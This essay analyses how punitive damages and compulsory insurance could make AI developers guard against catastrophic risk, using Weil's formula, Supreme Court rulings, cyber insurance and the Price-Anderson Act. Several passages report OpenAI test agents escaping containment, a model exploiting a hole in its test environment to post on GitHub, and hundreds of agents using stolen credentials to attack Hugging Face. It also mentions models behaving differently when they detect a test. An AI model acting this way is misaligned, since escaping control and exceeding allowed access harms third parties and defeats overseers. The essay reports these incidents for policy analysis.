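The least likely harms can account for most of the damages. In the interview with AXRP, Weil imagines a system that might kill a million people, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or wipe out humanity, with a probability of 1 in a million. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second. Almost 99 per cent of the damages would therefore come from the risk of extinction, which nobody has any experience of measuring.

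### The formula

One dangerous system may injure many people, so courts need a way to divide the charge among their lawsuits. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive award, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected uncollectable harm, which is $2 billion in the clinical trial. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensatory damages expected from the developer's conduct. Each volunteer suffered 1 per cent of the total harm, so each receives 1 per cent of $2 billion.

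The last part of the formula uses Weil's elasticity to give more weight to injuries whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. EP is the elasticity for the plaintiff's injury, and EA is the average for all the injuries the system causes. Suppose the system had also leaked patients' records, doing another $10 million of harm, and that the elasticity is 1 for deception but only 0.2 for leaks, so the average is 0.6. The deceived volunteers would then share $1.67 billion and the patients $333 million, even though the harm to each group was equal.

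Weil designed the formula so that a developer could not reduce the charge just by having fewer small accidents. If a filter halved the expected harm from deception but left the catastrophic risk unchanged, CT would halve and each award would double, so the developer would expect to pay as much as before. It could avoid the charge only by preventing the smaller harms altogether. A precaution that halved the catastrophic risk would halve N, and therefore every award, even if it prevented no small accidents.

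The formula defines CT as expected harm, but Weil suggests measuring it by adding up the harm the system actually did before its developer withdrew it. The two figures agree only if the smaller harm was bound to happen. Suppose the clinical trial had a one-in-ten chance of going wrong, so that the actual harm was $10 million but the expected harm was $1 million. If the court uses $10 million, it awards $2 billion in total, and a developer looking ahead expects to pay a tenth of that, or $200 million, for a $2 billion risk. If it uses $1 million, it awards $20 billion, and the developer expects to pay the full $2 billion. Only expected harm makes the developer bear the whole risk, but using it requires a jury to also estimate how likely the near miss was.

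### How large must each award be?

Suppose a system has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The average loss is $100 million a year, but the developer would pay nothing if no court survived the catastrophe. If the system also has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a near miss, courts would have to award damages of $10 billion for each near miss to make the developer's expected payment equal the average loss.

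A shorter way to reach the same figure is to divide the cost of the catastrophe by the number of near misses expected for each one. Here there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, and $10 trillion divided by 1,000 is $10 billion. As near misses become rarer, the awards must grow:

| Yearly chance of a near miss | Near misses per catastrophe | Award needed for each | Share payable with $20 billion | Share payable with $200 billion |
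|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | $1 billion | All | All |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | $10 billion | All | All |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | $100 billion | 20% | All |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $1 trillion | 2% | 20% |

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that the size of the harms punitive damages can cover depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. If there are 1,000, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum that anyone could insure. If there are only ten, he thinks punitive damages are unlikely to make developers guard against the most extreme risks.

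When damages for a near miss exceed a firm's assets, the firm again has too little reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe. A developer with $200 billion can pay a $10 billion award in full. If it halves the risk of catastrophe, the award falls to $5 billion and the developer saves an average of $50 million a year, the same amount society saves. A developer with $2 billion would lose everything under either award, so it gains nothing from halving the risk. Near misses would still cost it an average of $20 million a year, so it has a reason to prevent them, but it could do that with a filter that leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged.

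The filter can save even a richer firm money. Suppose a developer with $15 billion uses it to halve the annual chance of a near miss to 1 in 200, without making a catastrophe any less likely. The award should double to $20 billion, but the developer can pay only $15 billion, so its expected payment falls from $100 million a year to $75 million.

If extinction is valued at $80 quadrillion, no private fortune could cover it. A developer with $200 billion could cover the risk through damages for near misses only if there were at least 400,000 near misses for every extinction. At that ratio, if the yearly risk of extinction were one in a million, a near miss would happen every two and a half years. Each would cost the developer everything it had, so it could pay only for the first.

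According to *Liability for AI Harms*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast with Weil, awards on this scale could make even small incidents "existentially costly" for major AI companies. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, which could pay part of such awards where the law allowed it. If a developer went into liquidation, US bankruptcy law would rank punitive damages behind the claims of ordinary unsecured creditors. This ranking would hardly weaken deterrence, because shareholders are paid last anyway, but it would leave less for the plaintiff and her lawyer and so give them less reason to sue.

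### What the Constitution allows

The US Constitution forbids states to take property without "due process of law", and the Supreme Court has held that this rules out grossly excessive punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a buyer discovered that his new car had been damaged and repainted before the sale. A jury awarded him $4,000 for the car's lost value and $4 million in punitive damages. Alabama's highest court halved the punitive award, but the Supreme Court found that even $2 million, 500 times his loss, was too much. It told courts to consider how blameworthy the defendant was, how the award compared with the actual or potential harm, and how it compared with the civil penalties for similar conduct.

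*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) was stricter. The Court struck down $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and that when the compensation was already large, punitive damages might have to be no larger than the compensation.

Weil's awards to the clinical trial volunteers are 200 times their compensation. If a court allowed a multiple of only nine, each volunteer would receive $900,000, for a total of $90 million, less than 5 per cent of the $2 billion risk. Weil acknowledges that courts are reluctant to approve high multiples, but cites some precedents that support them. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), for example, the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million award on an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions.

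That case helps Weil less than it seems to. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Nearly everyone who would die in an AI catastrophe is outside the case. If a life is valued at $10 million, a volunteer's own share of a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is worth $10. This rule is a more serious obstacle than the ratio, because it excludes most of N whatever multiple a court accepts.

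A legislature cannot override these decisions, but it might avoid some of their effects. The Court objected in *Gore* partly because BMW had no fair warning of such a large penalty, and a statute that set out the charge in advance would give that warning. A state could also collect the charge as a civil penalty, since it can sue on behalf of everyone at risk. The penalty would still have to satisfy the constitutional ban on excessive fines, and nobody knows how judges would apply that ban to a catastrophe that never happened.

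### Malice and recklessness

Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil expects to be unprovable in most cases of AI harm. He argues that this requirement doesn't serve deterrence, because a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent it, whatever its motives. State courts created most of this law and could change it, as could state legislatures or Congress.

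Courts would have to explain why an AI company should lose a protection that a careless surgeon or trucking firm keeps. A legislature could limit the change to AI and announce it in advance, which matters because developers respond to the liability they expect. Weil prefers legislation partly because courts can only decide cases as they arrive.

But dropping the requirement would make the constitutional problem worse. Blameworthiness is the most important consideration in *Gore*, and a developer that owes punitive damages under strict liability may have done nothing blameworthy. Weil's change is least necessary against developers that knew of a serious danger and ignored it, because they are the easiest to punish under existing law.

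### Can a jury estimate a one-in-a-million risk?

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* quotes a passage from Weil's 2024 paper in which experts give the jury a starting point for estimating the risk. The experts would first identify ways in which the system might cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would test whether the system was capable of it and how likely a capable system would be to do it. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the system is capable of causing a $10 trillion disaster, and a 1-in-10,000 chance that a capable system would cause it, the expected harm is $100 million, as in the earlier example. The total across all the scenarios is a lower bound, because it leaves out any danger that the experts did not think of.

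The second probability is very hard to measure. If a system behaves well in 10,000 test runs, the true rate of dangerous behaviour could still be anywhere from zero to about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the example, the same clean test record is therefore consistent with any award from nothing to $30 billion. This range assumes that the test resembles real use and that the system does not behave differently when it detects a test.

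Weil replies that every policy needs such an estimate. A regulator who sets a safety standard must also decide how much expense a given risk justifies, and must do so before anything has gone wrong. A jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks regulation avoids the problem. But a regulator can require a sensible test without putting a dollar value on extinction, which a jury has to do.

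Knowing about the failure can also mislead a jury. The award should reflect the risk a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer trained or released the system, given what it knew or should have known. The failure may show that the developer missed an obvious warning, but it may also make an unlikely event look inevitable. Jurors may find it hard to follow Weil's advice in the AXRP interview, which is to learn something from the failure without reading too much into it.

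He also argues in the interview that juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they err equally in both directions, because developers respond to the average award. That works only if the developer can pay the awards in full. Suppose the correct award is $100 billion, but a jury is equally likely to award $20 billion or $180 billion, which still averages $100 billion. Because a developer can't pay more than it has, one with $100 billion would pay $20 billion in the first case and $100 billion in the second, an average of only $60 billion.

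### Near misses that stay hidden or never happen

If reporting a near miss could cost a developer $10 billion, the developer has a strong reason to hide it. If outsiders discover one hidden incident in four, a developer that hides an incident expects to pay $2.5 billion, while one that reports it pays $10 billion. To make reporting cheaper, a court would have to award more than $40 billion for a hidden incident, which few developers could pay. A legislature could instead require reports and lower the award for developers that report promptly, but each reduction would also weaken the incentive to prevent a catastrophe.

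Some developers now report incidents voluntarily. According to Saunders's *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam*, OpenAI disclosed earlier failures to contain its models on 20 July 2026, the day before it admitted the Hugging Face intrusion. Nobody outside the company had noticed these failures. In one, a model found a hole in its test environment in about an hour and used it to post a public request on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI's lawyers might have advised against disclosing these failures if every such incident could support a claim for billions. American aviation instead encourages disclosure, because pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension.

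Large awards would give victims and their lawyers more reason to investigate, which would uncover some near misses. But only someone who has suffered a loss can sue. If a system escapes from a test and an engineer switches it off before it hurts anyone, there is no plaintiff, even though the danger may have been just as great.

Some catastrophes may also happen without a near miss first. A system might behave well until it can escape human control, or its first serious failure might be its worst. Weil concedes that punitive damages would not work well if catastrophes happened this way, and would then consider requiring approval before release. The threat of an enormous award also will not change what a developer does if its executives believe, even mistakenly, that they will never face a near miss.

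### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

The July 2026 intrusion looks like the kind of case Weil had in mind. OpenAI was testing experimental models without some of the safeguards on its public products. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

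The provable loss seems to be small. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) describes the data known to have been taken by late July, which were answers to a hacking test, as "fairly benign". Hugging Face could try to recover the cost of investigating the attack and securing its systems, along with any business it lost. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, initially asked OpenAI instead to publish the full record of what the agents did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. The record might help a jury work out how much worse the attack could have been.

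California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that its conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for an activity that endangers or interferes with the community as a whole. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

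The California Attorney General says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The unfair-competition law that the state cites allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so 80 incidents counted as one violation each would bring a maximum of $200,000. A court could reach a far larger sum by counting each person OpenAI misled as a violation. Neither method would base the penalty on the catastrophe that the tests might have caused.

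Weil's proposal would add that charge. Suppose Hugging Face proved a loss of $5 million, and a jury found that the tests had carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of an attack costing $500 billion. The expected harm would be $500 million, which the court would divide among the incidents that injured somebody. If more than 80 losses of control made some injury almost certain, the court would not have to increase the sum to account for the chance that no near miss would have happened. OpenAI, which probably has over $100 billion, could easily pay. The obstacle is the Constitution, since $500 million is 100 times Hugging Face's loss and most of the people at risk would be outside the lawsuit.

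If the jury put the chance at 1 in 100,000, the charge would fall to $5 million, which courts might well approve but OpenAI would hardly notice. Experts would disagree about which probability was closer to the truth. OpenAI could quote *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026), which argues that the real lesson of the breach is that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes, not that AI went rogue. Hugging Face could quote Amodei's warning about what more capable agents with similar flaws might do. But that warning concerns future systems, and the award would have to reflect the danger of the agents that OpenAI was testing in July.

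Malice may be easier to prove here than usual. California allows punitive damages when a plaintiff proves by clear and convincing evidence that a defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety in a despicable way. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in an environment with known flaws and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. If Hugging Face could prove all of that, and show that senior managers were responsible, it might win some punitive damages without any change in the law.

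The orders that California wants would avoid several of the problems with Weil's proposal. The state does not need an injured plaintiff to obtain them, so a judge could deal with escapes that hurt nobody. They would also bind a company too poor to pay damages, and the judge would not have to put a price on extinction. But the judge would have to know which changes would make the tests safe, and OpenAI knows more about this than any court. The state says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

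## Would compulsory insurance restore the incentive?

An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents has its own reason to check how safe the developer is. If the law made developers buy insurance, insurers would make some of the technical judgements that courts are badly placed to make. But insurance can also make a firm careless. Shavell found that insurance's effect on the firm's care depends mainly on whether the insurer can observe the firm's precautions.

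### How a premium changes care

The start-up in the earlier example has $2 million and an AI agent with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $500 million accident at a chemical plant. Spending $100,000 on testing would halve that chance but save the uninsured start-up only $10,000 in expected liability. If the law required $100 million of cover and the insurer could see whether the start-up tests its agent, a fair premium would be $1 million without testing and $500,000 with it. Testing would then save the start-up about $500,000, which is more than the $100,000 it costs, so the start-up would test.

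If the insurer cannot see whether the start-up tests, it must charge the same premium either way, say $1 million. After paying, the start-up has only $1 million left to lose, so testing reduces its expected loss by $5,000, half as much as before it bought insurance. Shavell calls this a premium-related moral hazard.

Firms that could have paid for the harm themselves lose their incentive more directly. If an insurer covered most of the loss for a fixed premium, a developer with $200 billion would have the same reason to skip precautions as one that expected a government rescue.

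Even a premium that doesn't depend on a firm's precautions makes the firm think harder about whether to operate. The start-up expects to pay $20,000 in damages if it is uninsured, but with compulsory insurance it must pay a $1 million premium before it begins, which is much closer to the $5 million of harm it can expect to cause. It would never buy the policy voluntarily, because most of the premium covers harm that it could not have paid for itself, and an accident would bankrupt it anyway.

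### Why not just require assets?

The law could instead require the start-up to hold $100 million in assets. An asset requirement keeps out firms with little to lose and doesn't make the firms it lets in less careful. But it would shut out this start-up even if its service were worth $10 million, twice the harm expected if it did no testing. Under the insurance rule, the start-up could operate for a premium of $1 million or less.

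Shavell proves that the best asset requirement is always lower than the harm a firm might cause. A firm whose assets fall just short of that harm is almost as careful as one that could pay in full, so banning it usually does more harm than good. He also proves that the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe care. If they cannot, insurance may be better in industries where the main problem is that too many firms operate, while an asset requirement may be better where it is carelessness.

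An insurance requirement can also exclude worthwhile firms if it is set too high. Cover for the full $500 million would cost $5 million, or $2.5 million with testing, but the start-up has only $2 million. It might be able to borrow the rest against its future income. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) argues that if a company has to slow down or change direction because it can't afford the premium, the system is working. That is true only if the premium reflects the risk. Insurers charge more when they are unsure of the risk, so a safe but unfamiliar product could become too expensive to insure.

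### What insurers can do, and whether they do it

An insurer can charge a risky firm more, inspect it, require particular safeguards, make it pay part of every loss, or refuse to cover it. Where the law requires insurance, a firm that no insurer will cover has to close, so insurers together have something like the power to license. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, has its own engineers inspect each plant and adds a surcharge to the premium if they find problems.

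Weil thinks insurers would do this work better than the private auditors that several recent bills would license. Developers would choose and pay the auditors, as issuers of securities chose credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and would tend to favour lenient ones. An insurer that approves a dangerous company has to pay the resulting claims. Weil gives the example of UL, the American product-testing organisation, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. They needed honest reports on electrical equipment because they paid claims when buildings burned.

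In practice, insurers have a mixed record. Trout cites Cohen and Dehejia's 2004 study of traffic deaths, which found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. He also cites research on drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and became 30 per cent safer once the monitoring started. Both findings fit Shavell's theory well, since the insurer could observe only the monitored drivers. Studies of pollution insurance found that cover sometimes made small, frequent leaks worse but seemed to reduce catastrophic ones such as oil spills. The Texas drilling bonds also worked where insurers could tell careless producers from careful ones.

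### The disappointing example of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and data theft, may be the closest precedent for AI. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped insurers would use claims to learn which defences worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them.

The market grew, but *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), by the insurance scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff, argues that the insurance did little for security. According to the paper, insurers rely mainly on long questionnaires, which may reveal that a company encrypts its data but not that it does so badly. Most insurers then set the premium by the company's revenue and industry, so a company that spends more on security pays the same as a similar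 one that doesn't.

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff 2025) explains why insurers did not look more closely. Brokers and customers wanted quick, unobtrusive checks, and an insurer that demanded more could lose business to its competitors. Insurers also had little data, because companies did not have to report most attacks and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. After an attack, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes prefer that nobody record which safeguards were missing, in case a plaintiff obtains the record. Leaving no record reduces the company's liability but makes the next attack harder to prevent.

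Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same of AI insurance, except for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and common enough to produce good data. Experts agree even less about how to make an AI model safe than about how to secure a computer network. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather the government required developers to report harms and carry out audits and tests.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some safeguards to require, such as a second proof of identity at login. He adds that an insurer can cheaply test an AI model by trying to make it misbehave, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Even a premium based only on a firm's size rises as the firm grows, so it discourages reckless expansion, the same benefit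 Shavell found when insurers cannot observe care.

Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, but this shows only that insurers can predict their total losses. They would make the same profit if every customer were careless and paid a premium to match. Even CSIS, a think tank that wants more AI insurance, says the cyber market matured without developing the means to verify what customers do, so underwriters could price risk but could not make customers reduce it.

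### When insurers do make firms safer

In his 2025 article, Trout tries to explain why insurers succeed in some industries and fail in others. They work hardest on large policies, because inspecting one big customer costs much less than inspecting a thousand small ones. People in the industry told him policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Insurers that specialise in one industry also do better, and nearly all the best-known successes involve mutual insurers, which belong to the firms they insure. An insurer without competitors has more reason to pay for safety research, since no rival can use the results to undercut it.

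Trout also thinks insurers do more good under strict liability. Under negligence, an insurer can reduce its claims by hiring better lawyers, which may be cheaper than making the customer safer. An insurer that covers a whole industry could also keep claims down by keeping everyone's standards low, because courts judge care largely by what other firms in the industry do.

An AI catastrophe would also be unlike anything insurers have paid for before. Trout compares four kinds of cover to see how they have coped with rare disasters:

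| Cover | What insurers priced well | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Premiums easily covered claims in 2017, despite the NotPetya attack, which cost insurers $3 billion | Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 |
| Pandemic | Life insurers had planned for epidemics and coped with Covid-19 | Insurers of lost business income had not foreseen long lockdowns |
| Nuclear | Premiums implied one serious accident every 400 reactor-years, which proved fairly accurate | No ruinous loss so far, but policy limits exclude the worst accidents |
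| Terrorism | After 2001, insurers began to use models and to charge some industries more | Before 2001, most commercial policies covered terrorism at no extra charge |

Trout concludes that insurers can price known dangers, even with little data, but that dangers they have not imagined can ruin them. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many then stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it. At O'Hare airport in Chicago, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

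The nuclear case is his best evidence. A 1975 government study put the risk at one serious accident in 20,000 reactor-years, a fiftieth of the insurers' implied figure, and later accident records were closer to the insurers' figure. The insurers may have been right partly by luck, because they charge extra when they are unsure, so a high premium can reflect caution as well as knowledge. Their confidence was also limited, since American Nuclear Insurers offers little more cover today, after inflation, than in 1957.

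### A broad mandate or a narrow one?

Trout uses these lessons to compare two possible laws for AI:

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harm covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent accidents | Named catastrophes, such as a biological attack or the failure of critical infrastructure |
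| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions for catastrophe | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the firm's own subsidiary | A financially strong insurer independent of the firm |

He expects the broad mandate to do little good. Insurers would compete for the new market with small policies, exclude catastrophes as many already do, and wait for claims before working out what to charge. The largest companies would use a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Alphabet and Microsoft already have them. If a captive pays for its parent's accident, the money only moves within the group, and no outsider has checked whether the parent was careful. Many existing insurance laws also let a firm count its own assets towards the required sum. If the mandate did the same, Anthropic could comply without buying any cover.

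The narrow mandate would force an independent insurer to study the catastrophes it covers, because a single claim could cost it $2 billion. But it would hardly change how much a rich developer could pay, since adding $2 billion to Anthropic's $200 billion is an increase of only 1 per cent. By contrast, $100 million of cover would let the start-up at the chemical plants pay about 50 times as much as it could uninsured. Only the broad mandate would apply to the start-up, which has by far the weaker incentive to take care. Insurers are unlikely to inspect thousands of firms like it, so they would need a cheap standard test that every policyholder had to pass. Without such a test, Shavell's theory implies that insurance could make these firms less careful.

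The premium would also be a small expense for a rich developer. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover might cost 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit each year, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 per cent for a typical cyber policy. At 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which Anthropic earned in about a day in the third quarter of 2026. A 50 per cent discount for safety would save a developer $100 million a year, which alone would not pay for a precaution costing $300 million a year. An insurer would influence such a company mainly through the power to inspect it and to refuse cover.

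### An insurer owned by the developers

Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would offer much more than $500 million of this cover, so a narrow mandate would probably need a new kind of insurer. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026) proposes a mutual owned by the frontier developers. With its members' money at risk, the mutual would enforce safety standards, organise peer review of incidents and pool safety research. Rajiv Dattani wrote the paper with Trout and Rune Kvist. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs Trout, so all three have a commercial interest in AI insurance.

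Trout's earlier articles describe how a mutual might work. Each member would pay a premium based on its risk and level of activity, and no single member would control the board. Developers could lend the mutual their engineers, as nuclear operators do, giving it expertise that ordinary insurers lack. Any surplus would go back to the members, so cover should cost them less than a commercial policy. If developers still would not cooperate, the government could make cover compulsory and force insurance companies to provide it jointly at a higher price. American Nuclear Insurers is a joint venture of this kind, while a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers other nuclear risks.

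In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and paid for better firefighting equipment. But a mutual of householders is a poor guide to a mutual of AI developers, which would have perhaps five members, all competing to build the same technology.

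Suppose five developers in a mutual shared a $2 billion claim equally. The one that caused the harm would pay only $400 million, so it would have less reason to take care than if it paid alone, unless the mutual charged it more afterwards. The other four would pay the remaining $1.6 billion, so they would have good reason to inspect it. But it would be especially reluctant to show its unreleased models to competitors. The members might also agree on standards that suit them all, or that a newcomer could not meet. Trout notes that federal law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law but not from the ban on boycotts, so the mutual could not exclude a company arbitrarily.

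The members may also share mistaken beliefs. Trout hopes insurers will correct the optimism of AI founders, but a mutual run by those founders' companies and staffed with their engineers might share it. An insurer jointly run by outside companies would be more independent but would know less about the models.

### How can anyone price a loss that has never happened?

A fair premium is the probability of a claim multiplied by its expected size, and nobody has measured either for an AI catastrophe. One way to estimate the size is to copy an exercise from the federal terrorism insurance programme, as the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors propose in AI Frontiers. Every year the US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. Insurers have had to take part since 2017, unless they earn less than $10 million from the relevant kinds of policy,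 and at least 90 per cent respond.

In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the exact coordinates of the crash and tells them to assume that cloud service returns within a week. Each insurer estimates its losses from damaged buildings, interrupted business and disability claims, and how much of the total the government would have to cover. An earlier exercise, based on an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The whole programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

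Carpenter and his co-authors admit that an AI catastrophe might spread around the world and set off other disasters, which would make it much harder to describe than a plane crash in Virginia. They reply that insurance against terrorism also looked hopeless in the autumn of 2001. Trying to describe an AI catastrophe would cost little, and might reveal that hundreds of ordinary policies would all have to pay for the same AI failure.

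Insurers' estimates of an attack's cost would be less useful for setting a developer's premium, because insurers also need to know how likely an attack is. A developer with $2 billion of cover might cause a $240 billion disaster. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the fair premium is $2 million, but if it is 1 in 100,000, the fair premium is $20,000. Raising the estimated loss to $500 billion would change neither premium, because the insurer pays at most $2 billion.

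Weil argues that an insurer can cover a developer without knowing the true probability of a catastrophe, as long as it can set a price it is willing to accept. Insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of failures. For AI, he would base the premium on the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer deploys its models. Developers would pay more for systems that are hard to evaluate, which would give them a reason to be open. Policies would last a year, and the insurer would reassess any developer that began a major new training run or released a model for anyone to download.

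Weil expects competition to keep prices accurate for harms that are reasonably likely, because an insurer that charges too little soon loses money. For a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year, an insurer could charge far too little for decades without finding out, while winning customers from more cautious rivals. A mutual or a single joint insurer would avoid this race to cut prices, but it would have no competitor to show that its estimate was wrong.

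### Above the policy limit

Even an accurate premium reflects only what the insurer might have to pay. In Shavell's model, a strictly liable firm with $20 billion of assets and $20 billion of cover behaves roughly as if it had $40 billion, provided the insurer can observe its care. It therefore buys the $300 million precaution from the first example, which is worth buying only with at least $30 billion at stake, but not the $900 million version, which requires $90 billion. The firm and its insurer are together judgment-proof for any harm above $40 billion.

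Once damages exceed the firm's assets and insurance coverage combined, neither the firm nor the insurer has a financial reason to reduce them further. Under a policy with a $20 billion limit, an emergency shutdown system that reduced the damage from an accident from $1 trillion to $100 billion would save neither of them money. The firm would lose all its assets and the insurer would pay the full $20 billion in both cases. If the accident left no working courts, the insurer would probably pay nothing, so an actuarially fair premium would include no charge for the risk of extinction.

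The insurer must also be able to pay up to the limit. If it sold $20 billion of cover to each of five developers and the same flaw caused accidents at all of them, it would owe $100 billion. Insurance regulators would have to make it hold enough capital to pay that amount, which would raise premiums.

Weil accepts that for the most extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of dangers that premiums don't reflect. He expects that most of the precautions insurers demand will also reduce those dangers. As with lawsuits over smaller harms, that holds only if the cheapest way to prevent ordinary claims also makes a catastrophe less likely.

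Losses above the limit would need another source of cover. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance with an industry pool for recurring smaller losses and federal reinsurance for the largest ones.

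## Who could pay beyond the firm and its insurer?

The American nuclear industry has had layers of this kind for decades. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a reactor's private insurance pays first after an accident, and then every reactor operator in the country contributes. Victims can collect far more than one operator's insurance would provide, but the operator that caused the accident owes no more per reactor than any other. Proposals for AI face the same difficulty, because more money for victims does not by itself make a developer more careful.

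### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, insurers would cover a reactor for at most $60 million, and power companies and equipment makers told Congress that they would stay out of the industry unless it limited their liability. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how the Act capped liability for one accident at $560 million, of which the government would pay $500 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a levy on reactor operators. By November 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its licence, the government no longer had to contribute for reactors of that size.

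The cap now rises with inflation, the number of reactors and the amount of insurance on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total at about $16.3 billion:

| Source of money | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million |
| Levy of up to $158 million on each of 95 reactors | $15 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 per cent on the levy | $750 million |

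According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a site with one reactor pays an average premium of about $1.1 million a year for the insurance. Operators pay the levy only after an accident that costs more than $500 million. They pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so victims might wait over six years for the last of the money. Operators owe nothing above the total. Congress would then decide whether to compensate the remaining victims, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

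The cost of a severe accident could exceed the cap. Operators estimated in their licence renewal applications that the worst accidents would cost the surrounding area between $6 billion and $57 billion. A higher levy would cover more of this if operators could pay it. Arceneaux and colleagues examined several companies' accounts and concluded that the companies could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year. Above that, smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay, so a shared fund can be judgment-proof too.

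### Why the operator is liable

A nuclear plant contains parts from many companies, which might spend years blaming one another after an accident. Most countries therefore make the operator solely liable, whoever was at fault. This rule, which lawyers call channelling, protects suppliers, fuel transporters, subcontractors and consultants, as *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator* explains. In the United States, victims may still sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance and the levy pay the judgment.

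*Liability for Nuclear Damage*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, argues that channelling spares victims from working out who was responsible, and that the operator oversees every detail of how the plant runs. Channelling also makes better use of scarce insurance, because insurers do not have to cover 20 suppliers separately for the same accident. But a supplier that will never have to pay has less reason to be careful. In 2010 India gave operators a legal right to recover money from suppliers, which worried foreign companies. It repealed that right in December 2025.

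Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would channel liability for AI catastrophes to frontier developers, regardless of fault and up to a cap. Businesses that use the models can prevent some accidents, but he expects them to have less control as AI systems become more autonomous. He argues that a cap much above $200 billion would reduce developers' activity without making them more careful. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have paid nearly that much in 2024. It is now about equal to Anthropic's cash and half of Alphabet's net assets, so a $200 billion cap enacted in 2024 would already excuse Alphabet from damages it could afford.

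### Three Mile Island

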